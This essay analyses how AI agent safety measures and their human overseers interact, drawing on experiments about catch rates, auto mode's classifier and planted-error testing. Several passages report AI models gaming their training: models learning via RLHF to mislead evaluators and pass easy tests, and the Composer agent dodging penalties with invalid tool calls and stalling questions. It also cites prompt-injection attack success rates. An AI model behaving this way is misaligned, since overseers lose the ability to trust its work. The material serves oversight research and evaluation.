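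Harm doubles with the excellent overseer in the top row. The bottom row uses the overall catch rate of the testers Anthropic hired, who stopped 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. If they stopped checking entirely, their miss rate would rise only from 86.4% to 100%. That increase could cancel at most a 13.6% cut in harmful actions.

Losing oversight therefore matters most where oversight was good. A developer whose users already approve nearly everything can improve the model with little risk of making them more careless. A hospital whose radiologists catch nearly every error has far more to lose, and it can learn little about its own risk from a study of careless users.

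Anthropic's experiment also shows that a weak overseer may add little to a good classifier. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers stopped only six of the 116 it allowed. An overseer who caught 95% of those 116 would have missed about six.

Modest safety improvements can be the most dangerous. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of harmful actions when these make up at least 1% of all actions, but stops checking when the share falls below that. Cutting the harmful share from 1% to 0.9% then raises the share of uncaught harmful actions from 0.05% to 0.9% of all actions. The developer has to get the harmful share below 0.05% before people are safer than they were at the start.

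Real overseers probably don't change so abruptly. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold, but missed targets still fell from 3.5% of images to 0.3%. The higher miss rate cancelled only about 7% of the reduction that rarer targets would otherwise have produced. In the mammogram study, the miss rate was two and a half times higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, where cancers were about 50 times more common. Rarity alone seems to cancel only part of the safety gain, and a measure would backfire only if overseers changed more drastically, for example if a reviewer stopped opening the cases. The experiments can't rule that out for people overseeing AI agents, because the participants had been told to search every image and had no other work to do.

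### More actions and riskier ones

The residual failure rate is a share of cases, so total harm also depends on how many cases there are. If an agent attempts N actions, the number of harmful ones that get through is

N × p × m.

Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. If the number of actions also grew by 25%, the residual rate would have to fall by 20% to keep total harm the same. If auto mode halved the residual rate, total harm would fall by 37.5% instead of 50%, a loss of a quarter of the expected benefit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The same growth in actions would cancel a 68% cut in the residual rate, but the company's growth came from adopting AI in general, not from a safety measure.

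The 25% figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic doesn't describe its method or say which period or users it compared. Auto mode was optional when Anthropic published the figure, so users or their administrators had chosen it. Programmers who already give agents a lot of work have the most prompts to avoid, and they would probably ship more pull requests in any mode. Pull requests also vary in size, so a 25% increase in their number could reflect a much larger or smaller increase in actions.

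Even if auto mode did cause the increase, a company that also gets more useful work could find more total harm acceptable, and may reasonably care about harm per pull request. A customer whose data leaks gets no share of the extra output, so total harm better measures the risk to outsiders.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is some evidence that auto mode lowers the rate of harm. But the auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode, even if auto mode were no safer. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions of each kind there were, so readers can't tell whether total harm fell.

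People may also respond to protection by taking bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove less carefully and shifted some of the danger to pedestrians. Similarly, a user who trusts a classifier might give an agent access to a live customer database that they would once have withheld. Each missed failure could then do more damage, even if the agent failed no more often and the user caught the same share of failures.

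Later research on seat belts gives reason to doubt that people usually cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of American seat belt laws found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But drivers risk their own lives, while an agent's user may be risking someone else's data, so users may have less reason to be careful. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. It is unclear whether users of auto mode follow that advice or give their agents riskier jobs.

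### Recruiters with a better AI

The recruiter experiment that Mollick described directly tested whether a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one or none. He told them how accurate their AI was and paid a bonus of up to $20 for accurate decisions. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 more without it.

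Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, and followed its advice less often. They also made slightly better decisions. Collins calculates from the regression results that they were right 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for recruiters with the 85% AI and 72.3% for recruiters with no AI. So both AIs improved recruiters' decisions, contrary to Mollick's summary, and recruiters with the perfect AI did best.

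The AI's ten-point improvement therefore disappeared in the joint result. This is good evidence of a large offset but weak evidence of a backfire, because the one-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua did find a significant difference on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

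Carelessness alone can't explain the lost accuracy. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it when it was right much more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. In agent oversight, the equivalent mistake is refusing a safe command, which usually does less damage than approving a dangerous one. So the experiment is better evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI than that their reduced effort makes AI agents more dangerous.

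Dell'Acqua's instructions told recruiters that the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the worse one performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that any effect on the recruiters came from these words and not from the accuracy percentages. If so, a developer might avoid some of the loss by describing a new model less enthusiastically.

The advantage of the worse AI came almost entirely from experienced recruiters. This fits the idea that the best overseers' work can decline the most. But only 81 recruiters in the main analysis used either of the two imperfect AIs, so comparisons between subgroups are uncertain.

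Dell'Acqua's mathematical model also predicts that moderate improvements in an AI can reduce the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. A person with a useless AI does all the work and decides correctly. As the AI improves, the person starts to rely on it while it still makes mistakes, so joint accuracy falls. Further improvement raises accuracy again, and a perfect AI makes human work unnecessary. The experiment tested only two imperfect AIs, too few to trace this curve.

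### Umpires with a machine behind them

In professional tennis, the human response to a technical check seems to have increased its benefit. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. Officials still made the first call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. Because a challenge could now correct their mistakes, they could have become less careful.

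*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared 109 men's matches played before this review began with 589 played under it. Hawk-Eye recorded where the ball landed in both sets, so the researchers could also identify wrong calls that nobody challenged.

Under review, officials' first calls on balls landing within 100 mm of a line were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The kinds of error changed more. Officials wrongly called balls "in" 8.6 percentage points more often when they landed less than 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called balls "out" 4.1 points less often when they landed less than 20 mm inside it.

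Almog and colleagues think officials wanted to avoid the embarrassment of having an "out" call overturned. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the correction settles who won the point.

The researchers calculated how many errors would have remained if officials had kept making the same mistakes as before and review had corrected the same proportion of them. These are the results per 100 close calls:

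| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review began | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Predicted errors left after review, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Actual errors left after review | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Review was predicted to remove about 3.7 errors per 100 close calls. Errors fell by about 4.9 per 100, so the offset was negative and the benefit was about a third larger than predicted.

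That calculation treats both errors as equally bad. If a wrong "in" call did ten times as much damage as a wrong "out" call, the officials' response would cancel about 11% of the expected benefit. The same could happen when users oversee an AI agent. If they get complaints when they refuse a safe command but hear nothing when a classifier stops a dangerous one they approved, they may learn to approve commands when in doubt. They could then approve more dangerous commands even as their total number of wrong decisions falls.

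The tournaments did not introduce review at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the change. In the tournaments that Almog and colleagues could observe both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of error was smaller and could have been due to chance. The error rate for first calls on the closest serves also rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

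Even if review did make officials more careful overall, a classifier may not do the same for an agent's users. Officials saw their mistakes on a stadium screen within moments. Review also corrected only about a third of wrong "in" calls and a fifth of wrong "out" calls, so officials could not rely on it to fix their mistakes. A classifier that stops nearly everything dangerous without users noticing gives them much more reason to relax.

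### When careless approvals train the next model

A loss of oversight can also affect the next model, through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues worry about. If a company trains on tired users' approvals, its next model may produce more confident summaries and simpler-looking plans, which make errors harder to notice. The loop can start without anyone intending it, because counting approvals is easier than identifying the careful ones.

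The catch rate affects how strongly training encourages a model to be correct. Suppose an overseer approves every correct output and misses a share m of the faulty ones, and the developer rewards the model for each approval. Being correct then raises the chance of a reward by 1 − m, which is the catch rate, so the incentive is strong if the overseer catches 95% of errors but weak if the overseer catches 13.6%.

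The model can earn the same reward by making faulty outputs look correct as by making them correct, and the former may be easier to learn. But the pressure to mislead doesn't necessarily keep growing as overseers become more careless, because an overseer who approves everything gives no extra reward for accuracy or disguise. Training may then favour whatever else keeps users happy, such as working faster or asking fewer questions.

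*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training can make errors harder to catch. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is rewarded for outputs that people, or an automated imitation of them, rate highly. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

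Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. The reward for programs depended only on the two easiest tests, because human evaluators had mostly written simple tests of their own. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its code became less readable.

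In this experiment, the miss rate for programs rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level, although the evaluators had not become lazier. If the same happened to real overseers, training would have to cut the number of faulty programs by 38% just to keep the rate of undetected faulty programs the same.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on these numbers in a later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automated judge that gave the rewards never saw the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to give answers that sounded correct instead.

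Chandna and his co-authors repeated one of the three training setups with full passages and a newer model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, so the original effect may be partly real, but I would not rely on its size.

They also don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than from hired raters. Mitchell and colleagues' loop depends on users' approvals, so the criticism weakens their argument less than it weakens the experiment.

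*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but in a test called Marketplace the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study examined responses from an AI assistant, so it is only indirect evidence about whether agents would learn to disguise dangerous plans.

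Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, using its work for users, and the agent learned to exploit gaps in the training signal. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training.

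Cursor's experience shows that the risk arises in practice and that attentive developers can sometimes fix it. But Composer exploited the company's scoring rules, not a tired user's approval. A tired user's approval may be harder to detect, because in the data it looks just like a satisfied customer's. Training on such approvals could plausibly produce a new model whose errors people catch less often, but this is still a conjecture, because none of these studies followed the whole loop.

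### Will people adapt?

One objection is that these effects are temporary. People learned which search results to trust, and they may learn which agents to trust and when to check. Some evidence supports this. After tennis officials had a call publicly reversed, their later close calls in the same match shifted away from that mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed nearly twice as many hidden defects after seeing how their first solutions had done.

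Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents are harder to learn about than search engines. A person can read a search result and ignore it, but an agent's user has to keep track of a long plan and authorise actions while the agent runs. Agents also change quickly, and some improvements bring new problems. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better also made them hallucinate more tools and tool results. They also point to users who report difficulty paying attention, but these reports don't show that the difficulty will last.

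To adapt, people need to find out about their mistakes. Suppose a user reviews 50 requests a day from an agent and 0.1% of them are harmful. The user will see about one harmful request every 20 working days, and ten in 200. They will learn little from the ones they approve unless they later discover the damage. By the time they have learned how the agent fails, the developer may have replaced the model.

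People are more likely to adapt well to failures that are frequent and obvious than to failures that are rare and hard to notice. A user who checks an AI's output less after months of good behaviour is also adapting, sometimes sensibly, but only to the failures they have noticed.

### Will better alignment make oversight unnecessary?

Another objection is that developers will eventually make AI systems so well aligned, meaning so reliable at doing what people want, that checking them won't matter. This is partly right, because the residual failure rate can never exceed the share of actions that are harmful. Once p₁ falls below p₀m₀, the overseer can stop checking and each action will still be safer than before.

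That target depends on what share of harmful actions the overseer caught. If it was 95%, the developer has to make harmful actions more than 20 times rarer, but if it was 13.6%, a 14% cut is enough. For people who approve nearly everything, the objection is already largely right, and making the model safer will do more good than urging them to pay attention.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment can be good enough to make oversight unnecessary, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight today. They add that users want conflicting things, so no agent can behave perfectly for all of them. They point out that alignment methods based on human preferences depend on the judgement of people who may be tired or deferential. They would accept such training as part of the solution only if developers checked users' approvals against independent evidence of how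 well people were overseeing the system.

Developers are increasingly using feedback from AI models instead of people. Mitchell and colleagues think this further weakens human control, which seems fair. However, it would also stop approvals by tired reviewers from shaping the next model, so it could break the feedback loop they worry about. The risk is that the model would learn to make mistakes that the AI giving feedback doesn't catch.

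Someone also has to check whether the share of harmful actions is low enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of actions are harmful, reviewers would need to examine about 6,000 representative actions and find no harmful ones. If they notice only half of the harmful actions, they would need to examine about 12,000. A developer who wants to stop having people approve each action therefore still needs people, or some other trustworthy check, to audit the agent.

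The estimate could also be badly wrong. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that only 0.01% of a new agent's actions are harmful, but there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 5%, perhaps because the tests left out a kind of task. The expected rate is then about 0.06%, and more than four fifths of that comes from the 1% chance that the estimate is wrong.

Overseers can be useful in that case even if they miss most harmful actions. If 5% of actions were harmful, a person who reviewed every action and caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones would have a 97% chance of catching at least one in the first 500 actions. On average, about six harmful actions would get through before the first catch. Even one of those could be disastrous if it deleted a customer database, but the catch would give the developer a reason to stop the agent and investigate.

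## How to test a safety measure together with its overseers

A developer can't calculate in advance how much of a safety measure's benefit will disappear, because that depends on how overseers behave once they work with it. The developer has to test the AI, the measure and the overseers as one system and count the harm that gets through, which is called joint evaluation. Testing each part separately is cheaper, but combining the scores can give a badly wrong result.

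### Why separate scores don't multiply

Multiplying two checkers' miss rates gives the right answer only if their misses are independent, as the earlier example of an overseer and an assistant showed. If a classifier and a person both check every dangerous action and either can stop it, the share that gets through is

m × q,

where m is the classifier's miss rate and q is the person's miss rate on the dangerous actions that the classifier allows. For example, if the classifier misses 10% of dangerous actions and the person misses 80% of those, 8% get through, even if the person misses only 40% of dangerous actions in a separate test.

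The person's score in a separate test can differ from q because the actions that a classifier allows may be harder to judge, and because people may check less carefully when they know that a classifier is also checking. Testing the person and the classifier on the same cases shows the effect of harder cases, but finding out whether people become less careful requires testing them while they work with the classifier.

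Training can also link the model's score to the overseer's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a model trained on flawed human judgements is likely to make errors that reviewers miss.

Simulations often leave out these connections. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-assistance payments in the United States. In one set of runs, the share of detectable errors that the AI flags varies from 60% to 100%, while reviewers always correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. Better detection also brings more false flags in this simulation, so reviewers have more to read but succeed just as often. Keeping the correction rate fixed is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the AI's detection rate, but it can't predict what real reviewers would do.

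### One dangerous command each

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 hired testers also shows how to measure the overlap between people and a classifier. The testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor, knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Approving the planted command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. These are the results for the testers and for auto mode's classifier on the same commands:

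| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier's 89% alone.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, where refusals were most needed. Multiplying the two overall miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent, predicts that about 100 commands would get past both, and 110 did. The prediction is close only because the testers caught so few commands overall.

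If all the commands were different, a gap as large as the one between 14.6% and 5.2% would rarely arise by chance. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 116 it allowed were mostly copies of a few, the six catches are weak evidence of how people would handle the classifier's other mistakes.

The total of 943 also depends on who makes the final decision. If the classifier sent every command it blocked to a person who could overrule it, the system would stop only the commands that both blocked. That would be 137 commands if people behaved as the testers did, so the same two sets of answers would give a catch rate of 13% instead of 90%.

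Auto mode is somewhere in between, because only some blocks lead to a request to the user. Unlike the testers, a user who gets such a request has a reason to be suspicious. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending passwords outside the company, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This experiment didn't measure how often auto mode's users overrule a correct block, which is the most important thing to know about them.

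The experiment has other limits:

- Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands, and a different selection could have been harder for the classifier or easier for people.
- Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful, while having no project of their own to protect may have made them less so.
- Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall in catches from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated compares different people. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline.
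- The testers were not working with the classifier. The experiment shows how well they judged the commands it would have allowed, but not whether its presence would have changed their behaviour.
- Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

People can also add much more than they did here. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a production system in which people discovered about 70% of incidents by looking at its output. Automated tests and checks found almost none of the failures in which the output was plausible but wrong. The figures come from only 22 incidents, but they suggest that the value of a human check depends heavily on the kind of failure.

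### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions did not rely on artificial projects, as the experiment did. The sessions took place in May and June 2026 on accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own files, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

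The earlier figures, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, are for unrequested harm rated 7 or higher. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity.

The way sessions are flagged could distort a comparison of manual and auto mode. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 12 in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode then looks much safer, even though the same number of sessions did harm in each mode.

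Users had also chosen their mode, so the two groups may have given their agents different work. A random sample of all sessions, with the number of sessions in each mode, would remove the problem with flagging, but differences between users who chose different modes could only be ruled out as a cause by assigning modes at random.

### Which arrangements to compare

To test a new measure, a company could randomly assign some teams of overseers to the new arrangement and leave the others with the old one. Assigning whole teams keeps people in different arrangements from sharing a queue. Each team should keep its arrangement for months, because habits carry over. Someone who relies on a classifier on Monday may be less careful without it on Tuesday.

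| Arrangement | What the company learns |
|---|---|
| The old system with its overseers | How much harm gets through today |
| The new measure with its overseers | Whether less harm gets through in practice |
| The new measure with nobody checking | What the overseers still add |
| The measure switched off, with overseers who have used it for months | Whether they could cope if it failed |

Comparing the first two arrangements shows whether the measure backfires. The company should run the last two arrangements in a test environment, where a missed failure can't hurt anyone.

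It helps to test the safety measure without people too, because a human check can make decisions worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did 0.46 better than the stronger of the two when that was the people, but 0.54 worse when it was the AI.

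*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Researchers who had tested people only with and without the AI would have reported a gain of 14 percentage points and missed that the AI did better by itself.

A similar loss appears in newer research on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost all of them new since the 2024 meta-analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. *Confirmation bias* notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have disappeared as AI improved, but the 2026 results suggest otherwise.

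AI agents selected and read the papers for this update, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 at each stage. Just 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and these varied widely. People and AI together did better when they divided the work, but the update doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

The averages also don't estimate how well people oversee AI, because they mix results on speed, accuracy and creative quality. Gaube and colleagues define the most demanding form of effective oversight as the person and the AI together outperforming either one alone. Overseers can be useful without meeting that standard. For example, overseers who overrule many correct answers but catch a few disastrous ones may reduce both accuracy and harm.

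One reason to test with a safety measure switched off is to find out how much it contributes. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents for Anthropic with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated reviewer. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never in 720 attempts with it. Auto mode had the better final score, but Anthropic's models themselves provided almost all of that protection. No people took part, so the tests provide no evidence about overseers.

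Testing overseers without the measure can also show how months of working with it have affected them. A company can compare them with colleagues who never had it. If those who had the measure catch fewer failures, they may need practice before the company can rely on them during an outage.

The company should repeat the whole comparison after several months and whenever the agent, its permissions or the overseers' workload changes substantially. Overseers tested in the first week may still be suspicious of the new system.

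### Planting errors

A company can test a safety measure together with its overseers by planting errors. Waiting for real failures would take too long if they are rare, and would miss those that nobody discovers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring what share of planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It proposes planting them across all of an AI company's internal agent activity, because a test limited to the activity that monitors cover can't reveal gaps in coverage.

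Other fields already test people's work using cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the organization testing them already knows, or face sanctions.

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested both auto mode's classifier and Codex's automated reviewer with planted failures. They found no published test of the people at AI companies who review what such monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 after other software has filtered and summarised the rest. A monitor could therefore correctly flag a planted flaw that no person sees.

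To have a good chance of telling a catch rate of 50% from one of 40%, a company needs roughly 390 planted errors in each arrangement. At a realistic rate of one error in 1,000 cases, overseers would have to read 390,000 cases per arrangement. Fifty reviewers who each read 200 real cases a day could do that in about eight weeks, so planting errors in ordinary work is practical for a large team. A small company could plant errors at several higher rates and see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer, but this would give only a rough idea of the catch rate at one error in 1,000 cases.

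Planting dangerous cases also makes them more common, so the test may make overseers look more alert than they normally are. If one in every 1,000 cases is really dangerous and the company plants another, overseers see twice as many dangerous cases as usual.

Some of the planted errors should be hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. In the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a report that leaves out a failed test. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and most companies wouldn't know how realistic their own planted errors were either.

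A test's result can depend considerably on which errors it includes. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier test and 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers. It missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Changes to the classifier between tests may explain some of the difference, but none of the three figures is its general miss rate.

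Planted errors based on past incidents also can't show how overseers would handle a new kind of failure. In the production system where people found most of the incidents, an audit based on past failures would have stopped 87% of them from recurring but prevented none of them the first time. A company should therefore keep some planted errors secret from the people who build the safety measure, and have outsiders invent others.

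Overseers may be more careful if they suspect a test, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work, especially if they earn a bonus for finding the planted ones.

### What to count

The main result should be residual harm. A company can group failures into kinds and add up

n × (1 − h) × s

for each kind, where n is how many failures of that kind the agent attempts, h is the share that the whole system stops and s is the average damage from one that gets through. Planted errors provide h. A careful audit of randomly chosen cases can provide an estimate of n.

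Keeping the kinds separate also helps to explain a disappointing result. Suppose safety training cuts an agent's attempted failures from 1,000 to 200 a month, mostly by removing the obvious ones:

| | Obvious failures | Subtle failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted before | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Caught before | 480 (60%) | 20 (10%) | 500 (50%) |
| Attempted after | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Caught after | 32 (40%) | 6 (5%) | 38 (19%) |

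A developer who assumes that overseers still catch half of all failures expects 100 to get through after the training, but 162 do. If overseers had caught the same share of each kind of failure as before, 140 would have got through. So 40 of the 62 unexpected failures got through because a larger share of failures were subtle, and the other 22 because overseers caught a smaller share of each kind. Telling overseers to pay attention might help them catch the 22, but they need better tools or training to catch the 40.

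Residual harm can fall for an unacceptable reason, such as overseers refusing nearly everything, so the company should also record how many harmless cases overseers stop and how many hours they spend reviewing. If the new arrangement prevents more harm but needs twice as many reviewers, the company should compare it with the old arrangement with twice as many reviewers.

A company should also measure how long it takes to stop the harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide this time into the delays before a monitor raises a flag, before a person reviews it and before someone fixes the problem. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours, which a test that ended at the flag would have missed.

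Sometimes nobody fixes a flagged error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. Something flagged an error in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed it. An AI model classified the runs, and flags may work better in general because the sample contained only failures. Even so, a test that counted every flagged error as caught would have made these systems look much safer than they were.

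Approval rates, such as those for Claude Code's permission prompts, are easy to collect but can mislead, because they don't show whether people refused the right commands.

Review time is also a weak measure of how carefully overseers check. A prompt can stay open while the user is away, and a confusing prompt takes longer to read without being easier to judge. Experienced reviewers may also be faster because they know where to look. If managers set a minimum time, people can wait it out and then click "approve". Asking overseers how careful they were doesn't solve the problem, because people who miss errors are often confident that they checked properly.

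Metrics such as review time can still serve as warnings. If the typical review time falls from 40 seconds to two, a manager should plant some errors and find out why reviews got faster.

### The cost of watching overseers

Testing overseers means monitoring people at work, which can harm them and distort the results. If fear of blame makes overseers refuse every doubtful case, the catch rate rises, but so do false alarms. Others may spend effort guessing which cases are tests, or leave for a job with less surveillance.

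Besides being open about planted errors, a company can limit this by reporting results for teams instead of individuals. It should collect only the data it needs, since recording every keystroke adds little to a record of which planted errors got through. Team results make it harder to identify a person who needs help, but a company that wants honest behaviour in its tests should probably accept that.

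Testing users who aren't employees raises a further problem, because an AI company that showed paying customers fake dangerous commands without their agreement would be experimenting on them. It could ask for volunteers, but they may be more careful than other customers.

### How much human review does a system need?

A joint evaluation can also help a company decide how many cases people should review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY. The company sets a target for the share of cases that the AI and its reviewers must together get right. It looks for the least human review that meets the target on one set of cases, then tests that amount of review on another set.

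The researchers tried this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and people would review the answers below a chosen level of confidence. The share of cases that end up right is

c × a + (1 − c) × r,

where c is the share accepted without review, a is the AI's accuracy on those and r is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

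Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, with GPT-5.4 right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 right 72.5%. But to reach 76% accuracy, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. For 10,000 cases, that is 960 more reviews for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 needed fewer because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

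The size of the gap is less certain than it looks, because a system that gives only a few levels of confidence has few possible thresholds. Sonnet 5 and its reviewers would have reached 85.6%, and GPT-5.4 and its reviewers 82.8%, both well above the target.

No people reviewed the answers. Instead, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right with every system, although they acknowledge that the cases sent to people may be unusually hard. This assumption again treats the overseer's performance as fixed. It also means that no system could be more than 90% reliable. To reach a target of 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of every system's answers.

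The researchers also calculated how accurate the reviewers would have to be. The arrangement with Sonnet 5 meets the 76% target if reviewers get at least 67.7% of their cases right, while the one with GPT-5.4 requires at least 80.5%. A hospital could check whether its reviewers reach the required level by including cases with known answers among those it sends them. If the reviewers got 75% right, the arrangement with Sonnet 5 would meet the target and the one with GPT-5.4 would not, although the two systems are about equally accurate on their own.

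### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. This requirement probably doesn't cover most programmers who approve a coding agent's commands. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain after the Act's other safeguards, so overseers have to handle the cases that technical measures don't resolve.

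Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed its duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by Annex I, which deals with regulated products. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

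The text of Article 14 says what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a catch rate or say how to measure one. A company could look for very different kinds of evidence:

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence from a checklist | Evidence from a joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice problems | They completed a training course | The share of planted errors they catch, by kind |
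| Remain aware of automation bias | They read a warning about it | Whether they catch fewer errors after seeing the AI's verdict |
| Disregard or override an output | The software has an override button | How often they override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone |
| Stop the system safely | The software has a stop button | The time from the first harmful action to a safe halt |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist that covers whether overseers are trained well enough to recognise risks and who is responsible for oversight. A company that can't answer these questions is unlikely to have good oversight, but good answers don't guarantee that overseers will refuse dangerous actions. The testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands Anthropic planted were professionals with a working button to refuse them.

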